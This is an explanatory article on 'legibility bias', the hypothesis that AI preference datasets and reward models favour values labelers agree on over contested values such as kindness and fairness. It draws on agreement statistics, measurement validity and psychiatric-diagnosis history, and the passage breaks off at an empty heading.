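# Legibility bias: when reliably labelable values crowd out values that matter

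## What is legibility bias, and how do values become labels?

Legibility bias is the hypothesis that datasets used to train and test AI models fill up with values that people label alike, such as factual correctness and following instructions, at the expense of values that people label differently, such as care, dignity and fairness, regardless of how much each value matters. To build these datasets, developers pay labelers to read a model's replies and mark them as correct or incorrect, harmful or harmless, or better or worse than another reply. Dataset builders often treat agreement between labelers as the sign of a good label, and this practice is the proposed cause of the bias. "Legibility bias" is not an established technical term. It covers several separate claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

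Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their father died on Sunday and asks how long they have to register the death. Reply A spends a paragraph on the loss and then gives the wrong deadline. Reply B gives the right deadline and one line of condolence. Five labelers compare the two, and all five say that A contains a factual error. They disagree about which reply is kinder, even though none of them has misread anything. Three choose A because it addresses the grief at length before turning to the paperwork. Two choose B because they think someone in that week wants an answer and has no use for a paragraph of sympathy from a machine.

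### From a judgment to a trained model

Before the five labelers see the replies, somebody has to turn a value into a question, and that step can lose much of what the value means. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 highly cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% never define or describe what they mean by values, yet 90% treat values as measurable and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. So a labeler who is meant to judge whether a reply treats the bereaved kindly tends to be asked which reply they prefer.

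Labelers then receive guidelines on how to answer. For the deadline, the instruction can simply be to look it up. For kindness, the guidelines can include examples and advice, but the labeler has to judge the rest. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. In the safety datasets the team examined, labelers often overrode what the written principles would suggest, according to the university's announcement, *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*.

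Datasets process labelers' answers differently. One well-documented example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released. Three to five labelers judge each pair of replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justify the choice in a sentence or two. They can also declare both replies invalid, which removes the item. The builders then keep the three scores closest to each other. If those differ by more than 2 points, they discard the item. Otherwise, they average the three scores and round the result.

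HelpSteer3-Preference asks only for an overall preference, but suppose that its builders had put our two questions separately. On accuracy the five scores might be +3, +3, +3, +3 and +2, and the stored label is +3. On kindness they might be −2, −2, −1, +2 and +2. The three closest are −2, −2 and −1, which average to −1.67 and round to −2. The two labelers who found B kinder have vanished, and a split of three to two has become a plain "A is better". Now suppose that the builders had hired only three labelers, who answered −2, −1 and +2. These scores span 4 points, so the item goes. The same difference of opinion leaves either a confident label or a hole, depending on how many people the builders asked. (With five valid scores the item always survives if "disagreement" means the gap between highest and lowest, since at least three of the five must fall on one side of zero, where no two scores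 are more than 2 apart.)

Wang and colleagues justify the rule by saying that a large gap suggests the task was too subjective or labelers overlooked something important. The rule treats these faults alike, although they are very different and the first may not be a fault at all.

Other builders take a simple majority vote, which records a three-to-two split the same way as a unanimous one. Some hire one labeler per item, so disagreement never shows. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) notes that the major public preference datasets either use a single labeler or merge several labelers' judgments into one consensus label. Builders can also select the labelers themselves. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI screened candidate labelers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, partly by how often they agreed with its own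 researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off.

The labels that remain usually take the form of preference pairs, each made up of two replies to one prompt and a judgment of which is better. Developers use them to train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, most often through the Bradley–Terry formula, which calculates the probability of a preference from the difference between the two scores. Ties are sometimes left out of this training. Wang and colleagues, for example, publish the items whose average rounds to zero but do not train the reward model on them. Developers then use the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely.

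The reward model gets a consistent signal about the deadline because the wrong answer loses in thousands of pairs. For kindness, some narrow wins look like clear ones, some similar pairs have opposite labels, and some labels are missing. Where labelers answer only the overall question, the wrong deadline may well decide the answer for all five. They then agree perfectly, but the label doesn't record what any of them thought about kindness.

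### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different labelers give the same item the same label. The crudest measure is the percentage of items on which they match. Its weakness is that two people who answer at random will also match on some items, so statisticians prefer coefficients that subtract the matches one would expect from chance. The best known, for two labelers and a fixed set of categories, is Cohen's κ (kappa), from 1960. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the formula:

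κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed proportion of matches and Pₑ the proportion expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each answer. Suppose two labelers judge which reply is kinder in 100 pairs:

| | Labeler 2: first reply | Labeler 2: second reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1: first reply | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Labeler 1: second reply | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

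They match on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so Pₒ is 0.75. By chance, both would choose the first reply in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and the second in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so Pₑ is 0.51. That makes κ = 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49, which means the labelers achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Researchers attach words like "moderate" and "substantial" to ranges of κ, though James points out that no set of thresholds is universally accepted. Weighted κ, which Wang and colleagues use, counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one, and Krippendorff's α can be used with any number of labelers and with missing answers.

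When one answer dominates, κ can be near zero even if two people almost always agree. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of whether AI assistants know when to apply a remembered preference, two people checked whether the request in each of 400 situations was natural and answerable. One said yes to 397 and the other to 394. They said no to different situations, so they agreed on 391 of 400, or 97.75%. But two people who say yes that often would agree 97.77% of the time by chance, so κ was −0.010. The same two people also judged whether the remembered preference applied in each situation, a question on which both answers were common. They agreed only slightly more often, 99.25% of the time, but κ was 0.985.

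Both figures for the first question are correct. The 97.75% is high because the two rarely objected to anything, and κ is low because they never objected to the same thing. Some other coefficients are designed to be less sensitive to this imbalance. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and matched on 90.4%. Their κ was −0.011, but two of these alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, gave 0.808 and 0.894 for the same ratings.

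This matters for legibility bias because the most important failures to catch may be rare. If one reply in fifty demeans the user, two labelers can reach 96% agreement or better without flagging any of the same replies, and a builder who looks only at the percentage will think the dataset covers dignity well. A low κ on a rare category can also mislead. Because the category is rare, a few stray answers may be enough to cause the low score, so it is weak evidence by itself that people disagree over the value.

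### Why builders want agreement

Builders have good reasons to check whether labelers agree. Labelers misclick, skim and misunderstand instructions, and a builder who sees only the labels has few other ways to find out. Low agreement can also be a sign of vague guidelines or poor training, as James notes, and both are fixable. High agreement saves money too, because one judgment per item is enough when labelers reliably match, while a disputed question might need five or ten.

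Careful data collection also seems to improve training. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared sources of training data at different budgets. Models trained on a HelpSteer3 dataset, which used instructed labelers and explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on preferences inferred from votes on forum comments levelled off or declined, and in every model family they fell below the untrained baseline. The two sources also differ in style, since forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. The result therefore supports checking how a preference came about, but leaves open whether discarding disputed items helps.

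A label that another team could not reproduce also looks like a poor foundation for a scientific result, and readers and reviewers of a dataset paper expect an agreement figure. Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.890, which they describe as high reliability. They credit it to strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying scores and high-disagreement items. That removal makes the figure partly circular, because it measures how well the labels agree after the builders have taken out the ones that did not.

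Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labeling. They describe workers who, under threat of non-payment, suppress their own reading and guess what the client wants, which would produce agreement before any filter runs. They go too far, though, when they argue that high scores on the standard coefficients require builders to eliminate divergent labelers or labels. Some questions have answers that people share. In the PairPref check, two people working independently reached 0.985, and Lu and colleagues computed that figure before any answers were reconciled.

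### Four claims in one hypothesis

It is easy to slide from "people disagree about kindness" to "chatbots are therefore unkind". Between the two lie four claims, each of which could be true or false without settling the others:

1. Values differ in how consistently people can label them.
2. Builders select data, categories or labelers for consistency.
3. That selection changes what models learn.
4. What the models fail to learn matters.

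One way to test the claim about labeling is to have the same people rate the same replies on several qualities. *Poolwise* (2026) reports such figures for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the NVIDIA series. The reliability of a single rater, judged against the others, was 0.63 for correctness and 0.62 for helpfulness, but 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. However, coherence is not a morally contested quality, and its low score may reflect the imbalance already seen with κ. If nearly every reply is coherent, raters have little to agree about except the few that aren't. These differences in reliability are therefore not yet evidence that the important values are labeled least reliably.

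Some builders of reward-model datasets and tests disclose how they select examples. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset and benchmark for reward models, dropped 15% of its samples because labelers could not agree on the better output. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply as before in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better", but in only 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers then tested models on the "much better" cases alone. This choice is defensible, since inconsistent judgments are an unreliable standard, but it leaves the test without any close calls.

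It is harder to show that selecting the data changes the model. A chatbot is trained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained on preferences, and it may learn kindness from that text, so sparse or unclear preference data might do little damage. Testing this requires comparing models trained with and without the disputed items. Whether the loss matters depends on what the discarded judgments were. Xu and colleagues separate labeling errors, such as a misread instruction or an accidental click, from "human label variation", the legitimate differences between people who understood the task. Removing errors is an improvement, but removing variation is a harm only if someone can say what a model trained without it does worse, and for whom.

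### Contested and diffuse values

Values can be hard to label for two reasons, and the example of the grieving user has so far illustrated only one, which is that a value can be contested. Informed people understand both replies but disagree about what being kind involves. Fairness is often contested in the same way. Hiring more labelers doesn't resolve the disagreement and only gives a more exact estimate of how people divide.

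A diffuse value shows in many weak cues spread over a reply or a whole conversation. For example, an assistant might never be rude in forty messages but keep slightly missing the user's point. Ten labelers who read the whole conversation might all agree that it did not listen. If they saw only one exchange at a time, they would probably have no opinion or guess, and their guesses would vary. The problem is that each item is too short. Longer excerpts, or averages over more labelers, could reveal the shared judgment.

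Both produce low agreement scores, so the scores can't be used to distinguish them. A diffuse value may also be dropped earlier, when builders decide what is specific enough to ask about. *Omni-Reward* removed 23% of its samples because the criterion for comparison was too vague or too narrow, more than it removed because labelers disagreed.

### Where the name comes from

The word "legibility" goes back to the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott used it for what governments gain when they simplify a society so that officials can count, tax and administer it from a distance, with permanent surnames, uniform measures and land registers. Local arrangements that do not fit the register drop out of the official picture, and officials who act on that picture can damage what it omits. (Munir and colleagues write of "positional legibility", but there the word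 concerns the social position of the labelers.)

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) defines a more closely related idea, value capture, in *Value Capture*. It happens when someone with rich or half-formed values meets a simplified, often numerical version of them, and the simple version takes over their practical reasoning. For example, a couple on a European holiday refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. Similarly, after a magazine began to rank law schools in the United States by a formula, most prospective students seemed to care about the ranking itself, and aimed for the "best" school on the list instead of working out what they wanted from a legal education.

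Nguyen also describes a milder form, "application capture", in which people still describe their values in the old full terms but use a metric to make their daily decisions. A team that wants caring chatbots and accepts or rejects each batch of labels by its κ would fit that description. It would not fit a team that uses κ to find bad instructions and reads the disputed items before deciding what to do with them, since Nguyen exempts proxies that people keep under review. The parallel is limited because value capture happens to people and institutions, while a dataset can end up lopsided because somebody copied a filtering rule from an earlier project, even if no one's values changed.

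## Does agreement among labelers show that the right thing was measured?

Agreement shows that labelers responded to the same thing, which may not be the kindness, fairness or other value that the builders wanted to record. Suppose that five labelers compare replies to the user whose father died, and each independently decides to judge kindness by counting the sentences of sympathy. Their κ will be close to 1, but the dataset's kindness labels will record how long the condolences were.

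Psychologists have the same difficulty when they measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. They call these qualities constructs. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and expect test results to reflect. In a preference dataset, the constructs are qualities of replies, such as helpfulness, and the labels stand in for them.

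Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes failures of each. One model scored New York teachers by the changes in their students' test results. It gave Tim Clifford, a respected teacher with over 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Nobody's teaching changes that much in a year, so the scores were unreliable. Some American health-care systems chose patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost, on the assumption that the neediest patients cost the most. Cost was a reliable measure, since everyone who reads a bill sees the same figure, but it was not a valid measure of need. Black patients had less access to care and so ran up lower costs for the same needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model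 picked out were Black.

Agreement between labelers is only one kind of reliability. Another is test–retest reliability, the consistency of the same measurement over time, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* checked. A labeler can give the same answer every week and still disagree with everyone else, as expected when people have settled but different ideas of kindness. A third kind, internal consistency, is how strongly the answers to questions within one test correlate. Much of the psychological literature is about internal consistency, so its lessons need some adapting before they apply to labelers.

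Psychologists also dispute what validity is. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, which researchers support with several sorts of evidence. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) gives a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. The stricter definition is awkward for contested values, because "kindness" may name one attribute or several.

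### What more labelers can and cannot fix

A formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman connects the two ideas:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The observed correlation is how closely the labels follow the construct, and the true correlation is how closely they would follow it without random error. Reliability here is the share of the variation in the labels that is not random error, from 0 to 1. It is related to κ, but κ cannot simply replace it in the formula. The formula also assumes that researchers have measured the construct itself without error.

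A less reliable label can be the better measure of a value. Suppose a builder could label kindness with either of two questions. Label A records whether the reply expresses sympathy. Labelers answer it consistently, with a reliability of 0.81, but sympathy is only part of kindness, so suppose its true correlation with kindness is 0.5. Label B records whether the reply treats the user kindly. Its reliability is only 0.36, but its true correlation with kindness is 0.9. With one labeler per item, A has an observed correlation of 0.5 × √0.81 = 0.45, and B has 0.9 × √0.36 = 0.54.

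Now let five labelers answer each question and average their answers. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* labelers, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For A this gives 4.05 / 4.24, or about 0.96. For B it gives 1.80 / 2.44, or about 0.74. Putting these figures back into the first formula gives the following:

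| | Reliability of one labeler | True correlation | Observed, one labeler | Observed, five labelers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A: expresses sympathy | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Label B: treats the user kindly | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Adding labelers reduces random error, so it helps B a lot but hardly helps A, which has little random error to begin with. A's problem is the question itself, which stays the same no matter how many labelers answer it. A single labeler's answer to B is already better than the average of any number of answers to A. But a builder who required a reliability of 0.7 from individual labelers would keep A and throw out B.

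The builder can estimate 0.81 and 0.36 from the labels alone. Finding 0.5 and 0.9 requires independent knowledge of which replies are kind, which the dataset was supposed to supply. So builders usually lack the figure that would favour B, which partly explains why they rely on agreement.

The numbers are invented and show only that a less reliable label can be the better one. Many vague questions are probably both unreliable and invalid. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that labelers are judging the same quality and that their errors are independent. If all five labelers overrate long replies, averaging their scores won't remove that bias. When a value is contested, labelers may be judging different qualities, so averaging helps less than it does with diffuse values.

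Reliability also limits the observed correlation, which cannot exceed the square root of the reliability because no true correlation exceeds 1. At a reliability of zero, the limit is zero and the label carries no information, however well the question is worded. Just above zero, the label is usable but expensive. With a reliability of 0.04 and a true correlation of 0.9, a builder would need about fifty labelers per item to reach an observed correlation of 0.74, slightly less than B achieves with five. Anyone who defends contested labels has to show that the labels contain some signal and pay for enough labelers to extract it.

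### How the pursuit of reliability narrows a measure

In the formula, higher reliability always helps if the true correlation stays the same. But some ways of raising reliability change what the test measures.

Making a test more reliable can make it a worse measure, an effect the psychologist Jane Loevinger named the attenuation paradox in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts that Harold Gulliksen had already noticed it in 1945 and that Ledyard Tucker worked out the mechanism a year later. If an arithmetic test had twenty equally difficult and perfectly reliable questions, anyone who could answer one could answer all of them, so the only possible scores would be 0 and 20. The test would separate two groups perfectly but could not rank anybody within either group, so it would measure arithmetic less well than a test with some noise in it.

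Preference data can have a similar fault. If builders keep only the pairs on which every labeler agrees, most of those pairs may include one plainly bad reply. A reward model could then get every test pair right without being able to choose between two decent replies.

The paradox is easy to overstate. Lord (1954) replied in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that the usual correlation coefficient was the wrong tool for studying it. With a suitable coefficient, the paradox remained but covered a smaller range, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurred in real tests. Tucker's own practical advice, which Engelhard quotes in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, was that it is "safer for the reliabilities to be too high".

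A more common danger is that test makers choose questions because the answers to them correlate, and so leave out important parts of what the test is supposed to measure. Samuel Messick, a psychologist of educational testing, called this omission construct underrepresentation. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) show this in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*. They used 520 quiz app users' answers to 241 health questions and had an algorithm assemble three tests of 75 questions each, the first for internal consistency, the second for breadth and the third for both.

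In the test built for consistency, 12 of the 15 questions on healthy behaviour were about nutrition, and several had the same right answer, vitamin C. Questions on drug use and personal hygiene had disappeared. The broad test covered those subjects, but its consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 against 0.69. The compromise reached 0.63 with a wider range of questions than the consistent test, though most of its questions on healthy behaviour were still about nutrition. A builder may thus be able to recover some breadth at a small cost in consistency, at least with a large pool to choose from. Steger and colleagues had no data on the users' health, so they could not check which test predicted it best. (They had also prepared their pool with a disagreement filter of their own. Three raters sorted the questions into five subjects, and the team dropped 32 questions that the raters did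 not place unanimously.)

*Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory ‘Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice’ (KAP) Scale* (2026) examined dental technicians' views on sustainable practice. The researchers removed four attitude questions that correlated poorly with the others, all of them about the financial and practical burdens of going green. The remaining questions had a near-perfect consistency of 0.984, perhaps partly because they repeated one another. The four questions were phrased negatively, which may explain their low correlations, but without them the scale no longer covered cost.

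Part of the difficulty is a limited budget. Psychologists call the trade-off between breadth and reliability "bandwidth versus fidelity", terms that Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser borrowed from communication engineering in the 1950s. An hour of testing can measure one ability reliably or many abilities less reliably. A builder who can pay for 100,000 judgments faces the same trade-off, because collecting more judgments of each quality means covering fewer qualities.

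The social science method most similar to data labeling is content analysis, in which trained coders sort newspaper articles, speeches or interviews into categories. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom the agreement coefficient α is named, warned in the textbook *Content Analysis* that pursuing high reliability tends to sacrifice validity. A perceptive reader may find something in a text that other readers cannot reproduce, while coders with strict instructions may produce a repeatable reading that is too simple to be interesting. Krippendorff still insisted that analysts test for agreement.

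### The precedent of antisocial personality disorder

American psychiatrists have argued for decades over whether a more reliable diagnosis still identified the condition it was meant to. In 1968, the second edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) described the antisocial personality in a short paragraph. Such people were "grossly selfish, callous, irresponsible, impulsive, and unable to feel guilt", and a record of repeated offences was not enough for the diagnosis. Clinicians had to judge whether a patient matched this description. *Psychopathy and the DSM* (Crego and Widiger, 2014) cites a review of nine reliability studies in which κ, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.56 for the diagnosis of a personality disorder, with an average of 0.29.

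The sociologist Lee Robins followed up 524 people whom a child guidance clinic had seen thirty years earlier. Robins used 19 criteria, most of them with explicit thresholds. Repeated arrests, for instance, meant at least three non-traffic arrests. Lack of guilt had no threshold, and interviewers judged it by their impression of how patients told their own histories. Robins considered it one of the least valid criteria, largely because its assessment was so unreliable. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Feighner and colleagues shortened the list to nine items and dropped lack of guilt.

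DSM-III appeared in 1980, with Robins on the working group. Its diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder required conduct problems in childhood and a pattern of adult behaviour such as a poor work history, irresponsible parenting and unlawful acts. It defined recklessness as drunk driving or recurrent speeding, and promiscuity as ten or more sexual partners within a year. The new approach worked by its designers' standard, since this was the only personality disorder that clinicians diagnosed reliably in ordinary practice, without a structured interview.

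Hare, Hart and Harpur (1991), in *Psychopathy and the DSM—IV Criteria for Antisocial Personality Disorder*, accepted that the diagnosis was reliable but disputed what it was a diagnosis of. The criteria, which the Association had by then revised once, did not explicitly include callousness, egocentricity, manipulativeness or lack of empathy, although clinicians had long considered such traits central to psychopathy. As a result, the diagnosis took in criminals who had little in common psychologically, and missed people with a psychopathic personality who had not done the things on the list. Hare and colleagues call this "construct drift". They believe that nobody intended it, and that it came from relying on a fixed set of behaviours. (It is not quite right that DSM-III dropped lack of empathy. The 1968 paragraph names callousness and the inability to feel guilt, but not empathy.)

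Robert Hare had also developed a rival instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist. In its revised form, a rater interviews the person, reads the institution's files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2 using a detailed manual. Raters agreed well even on the traits that DSM-III had avoided. In an early study, an undergraduate with a few weeks' experience scored 71 prisoners, and the totals correlated at 0.91 and 0.95 with those of two experienced investigators. The checklist also predicted some outcomes better than DSM-III did. Among 169 forensic patients, a checklist diagnosis of psychopathy correlated at 0.56 with later violent offending, and a DSM-III diagnosis at 0.26. In a study of 231 federal offenders, however, the two diagnoses correlated with failure after release at only 0.25 and 0.20.

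The defenders of DSM-III had good answers. Thomas Widiger, who helped revise the diagnosis for later editions, and Cristina Crego argue that critics overstated the contrast between traits and behaviours. The DSM-III criteria included aggressiveness and disregard for the truth, and raters using the checklist also have to infer a lack of empathy from what a person has done. Raters may have agreed on the checklist largely because they all read the same prison record, which an ordinary clinician rarely has. Hare also doubted that the checklist would work well outside prisons. The half of the checklist on impulsive and antisocial living, which most resembles the DSM criteria, predicts violence and reoffending better than the half on callousness and lack of remorse.

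A field trial for the fourth edition supported both sides. The checklist's distinctive items, such as lack of empathy and glib charm, helped identify psychopathy in a prison, where nearly everyone has a criminal record. They were not especially useful in the clinical settings where psychiatrists mainly use the manual.

In 1988 the working group conceded part of the charge, acknowledging that DSM-III may have selected too many criminals and excluded non-criminals who lacked guilt and empathy. The revised edition of 1987 had already brought back lack of remorse. *The 'antisocial' person* notes that lack of empathy was still missing from the fourth edition, although the World Health Organization's manual included it. *What should be done with antisocial personality disorder* reports that antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy generally share more than half their variance. But *Psychopathy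 is a neglected public health problem* (2026) finds them far from equivalent, even though the current DSM treats the names as synonyms.

The low agreement on guilt was partly a product of the procedure. Interviewers who had only an impression to go on disagreed, while raters with files, a manual and some training agreed. A labeler who sees one exchange and a one-line question about kindness is more like the interviewers, so low agreement among such labelers is weak evidence that people cannot judge kindness consistently. A better procedure would cost more, though, and it wouldn't make labelers agree on what kindness is.

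Hare could also see which traits DSM-III had left out, because psychiatrists had been describing psychopathy for decades. Dataset builders often write the first definition of a quality themselves, so they have no older description to check for omissions against.

### Measuring contested qualities in AI

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement task like those social scientists have long faced with concepts such as democracy and ideology. They distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. The instruments are the guidelines, labelers and scoring rules, and the measurements are the results of applying them.

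AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, define a stereotype only at a high level, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts. Two workers who decide differently may have no disagreement about the sentence itself, or even about stereotyping, and a clearer definition could lead them to the same answer.

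But a clearer definition can also repeat what happened with DSM-III. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. One could define it by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease, and ask labelers to count them. Labelers would probably agree quite well, but they would miss slurs and the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", because neither is on the list. Wallach and colleagues propose writing the definition down separately, before anyone builds the instrument, so that people who know the subject but not the technology, including members of the groups concerned, can object to what it omits.

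Comparing a system's outputs with labeled data, which many developers would count as checking validity, relies on what Wallach and colleagues call "a single, very narrow definition of validity". A reward model that reproduces the labels on new items has learned the labels, including the ones that record the length of condolences. Other checks use evidence from outside the dataset. For example, a measure of demeaning text should not simply track negative sentiment, and it should give results similar to those of other sound measures of the same thing.

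*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of measuring the values of AI models. Language models rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote their own answers. For the 17 models and settings with complete data, each method produced a ranking of ten values by the weight each value seemed to have. The median correlation was 0.73 between the rankings from ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between the rankings from ratings and written answers. Ratings alone would therefore be a poor guide to the values in a model's own writing. Some of the gap may come from the software that inferred values from the text, since different scoring methods gave different results.

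People can agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it is fair. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and colleagues found it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that it was fair because a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Anyone with the data could reproduce both calculations. A system like COMPAS cannot satisfy both conditions when the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate that decision openly as a choice of values.

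### When a more reliable measure is an improvement

Sometimes a reliable measure should replace the judgment it started from. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first had the idea of temperature because some things feel hotter than others. But observers agreed on thermometer readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and gas pressure rose almost linearly with the readings. Physicists eventually had a theory that explained why. By then it would have been unreasonable to object that the thermometer ignored how warm things feel. However, the case for the thermometer included far more than agreement between observers, and labels for kindness have no supporting evidence comparable to the melting points.

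Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, doubts that we can generally choose measures that reflect what people care about and then make them as precise as a thermometer. Quantification in Ohnesorge's strict sense requires a scale on which equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, and few such scales fit the facts. Those who want to fit measures to the values of the people affected assume that there are many ways to build a good scale, but Ohnesorge finds no evidence for this.

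Early earthquake scales ranked intensity in each place by effects that residents cared about and could report, from slight shaking to general panic and disaster. The resulting maps helped people decide where and how to build. But the steps on the scales were not equal, and the different effects did not rise together. In 1935 Charles Richter introduced magnitude, a single number for each earthquake calculated from seismograph readings, and a later scale tied that number to the physical movement of the fault. Seismologists got a true quantity by redefining what the size of an earthquake meant, but the new numbers were of little use for mapping local danger.

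This is a serious objection to the view that builders could label care or dignity as precisely as correctness if they chose to, because the facts may not permit such precision. But it is a single case, and most labels don't need to be quantities in Ohnesorge's sense. Judging one reply kinder than another requires only ranking them. The objection is stronger when builders average scores from −3 to +3, because averaging treats every step as the same size.

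Seismologists revived the old intensity scales this century, using reports from ordinary people, because they needed to know how strongly the ground shakes in each place. Ohnesorge does not conclude that the scales were worthless.

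## Are some values harder to label consistently than others?

Answering this requires many people to judge the same material for many values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Values?* with 1,079 people in the United States and 5,211 posts from the social network X. They took their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked for goals that guide people's lives in every society. The current version has 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and dependability, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as dominance and concern for all people, tend to conflict.

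Each person rated 30 posts for how strongly each post reflected the values, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly), and typically six people rated each post. Everyone first trained on four invented posts with clear answers and had to get each one right to continue. The team then turned away anyone who failed three or more of four test posts.

Even so, the average rank correlation between two people who rated the same post was only 0.201. (A rank correlation of 1 means both people put the 19 values in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.) One post was about a football player who publicly thanked a fourth-grade teacher. One labeler took it as a story about thanking the people who inspire us, which suggests caring and dependability, while another took it as a story about the player's success.

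The figure probably understates how much people agree. Most ratings are 0. If two people each see a single value in a post and choose different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any value, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out. The procedure may also have added some disagreement. Labelers first marked whether a post emphasised outcomes for oneself or for others, then went on only to the values under the branches they had marked. Two people who read the football story differently at the first step might never have reached the same values.

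### Common values and rare ones

For each value, Epstein and colleagues also calculated the average gap between one person's rating of a post and the mean rating from the others who saw it. To make sure rare values turned up, they had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick posts likely to express each value. The table gives the gaps for six values, along with people's average ratings of the posts GPT-4o picked for each value and of the remaining posts.

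| Value | Gap between one person and the crowd | Average rating, picked posts | Average rating, other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Resources (wealth and status) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

People diverge most over caring and humility and least over money, power and safety. This is weaker support for legibility bias than it looks, because the values with small gaps are also the ones that people rarely see in posts. Suppose six people rate ten posts for personal security. Everyone answers 0 on nine of the posts, and on the tenth, one person answers 6 and the other five answer 0. The average gap between two raters is 2 on that post, but only 0.2 over all ten. Personal security would then look even more consistent than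 it does in the table, although no two people agreed that a post expressed it.

A crude correction is to divide each gap by the average rating. This gives 1.4 to 1.8 for dominance, depending on which of the two averages one uses, and 1.1 to 1.2 for humility. So people were less consistent about dominance than about humility, relative to how much of each they saw. The correction is too rough to justify reversing the ranking, but the uncorrected ranking clearly isn't reliable either.

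Humility and caring have the same gap, but people were probably less consistent about humility. They gave much higher ratings for caring to the posts that GPT-4o had picked for it, so people and model must have been responding to some of the same cues. For humility the picked posts scored hardly higher than the rest, and it was the only one of the 19 values for which the difference was not statistically significant. (The model may just be bad at spotting humility.)

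For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly labelers held the value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post. This suggests that people project their own values onto what they read. However, the eight include dominance, resources and personal security, but not caring, humility or dependability, so projection is probably not the main cause of the largest gaps.

At least some of the disagreement was systematic. A version of GPT-4o trained on the posts with the highest agreement produced ratings that correlated at 0.294 with those of individual people. Adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised the correlation to 0.334. The gain is modest, but there would have been none if people had differed only through carelessness.

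### Agreement about moral foundations

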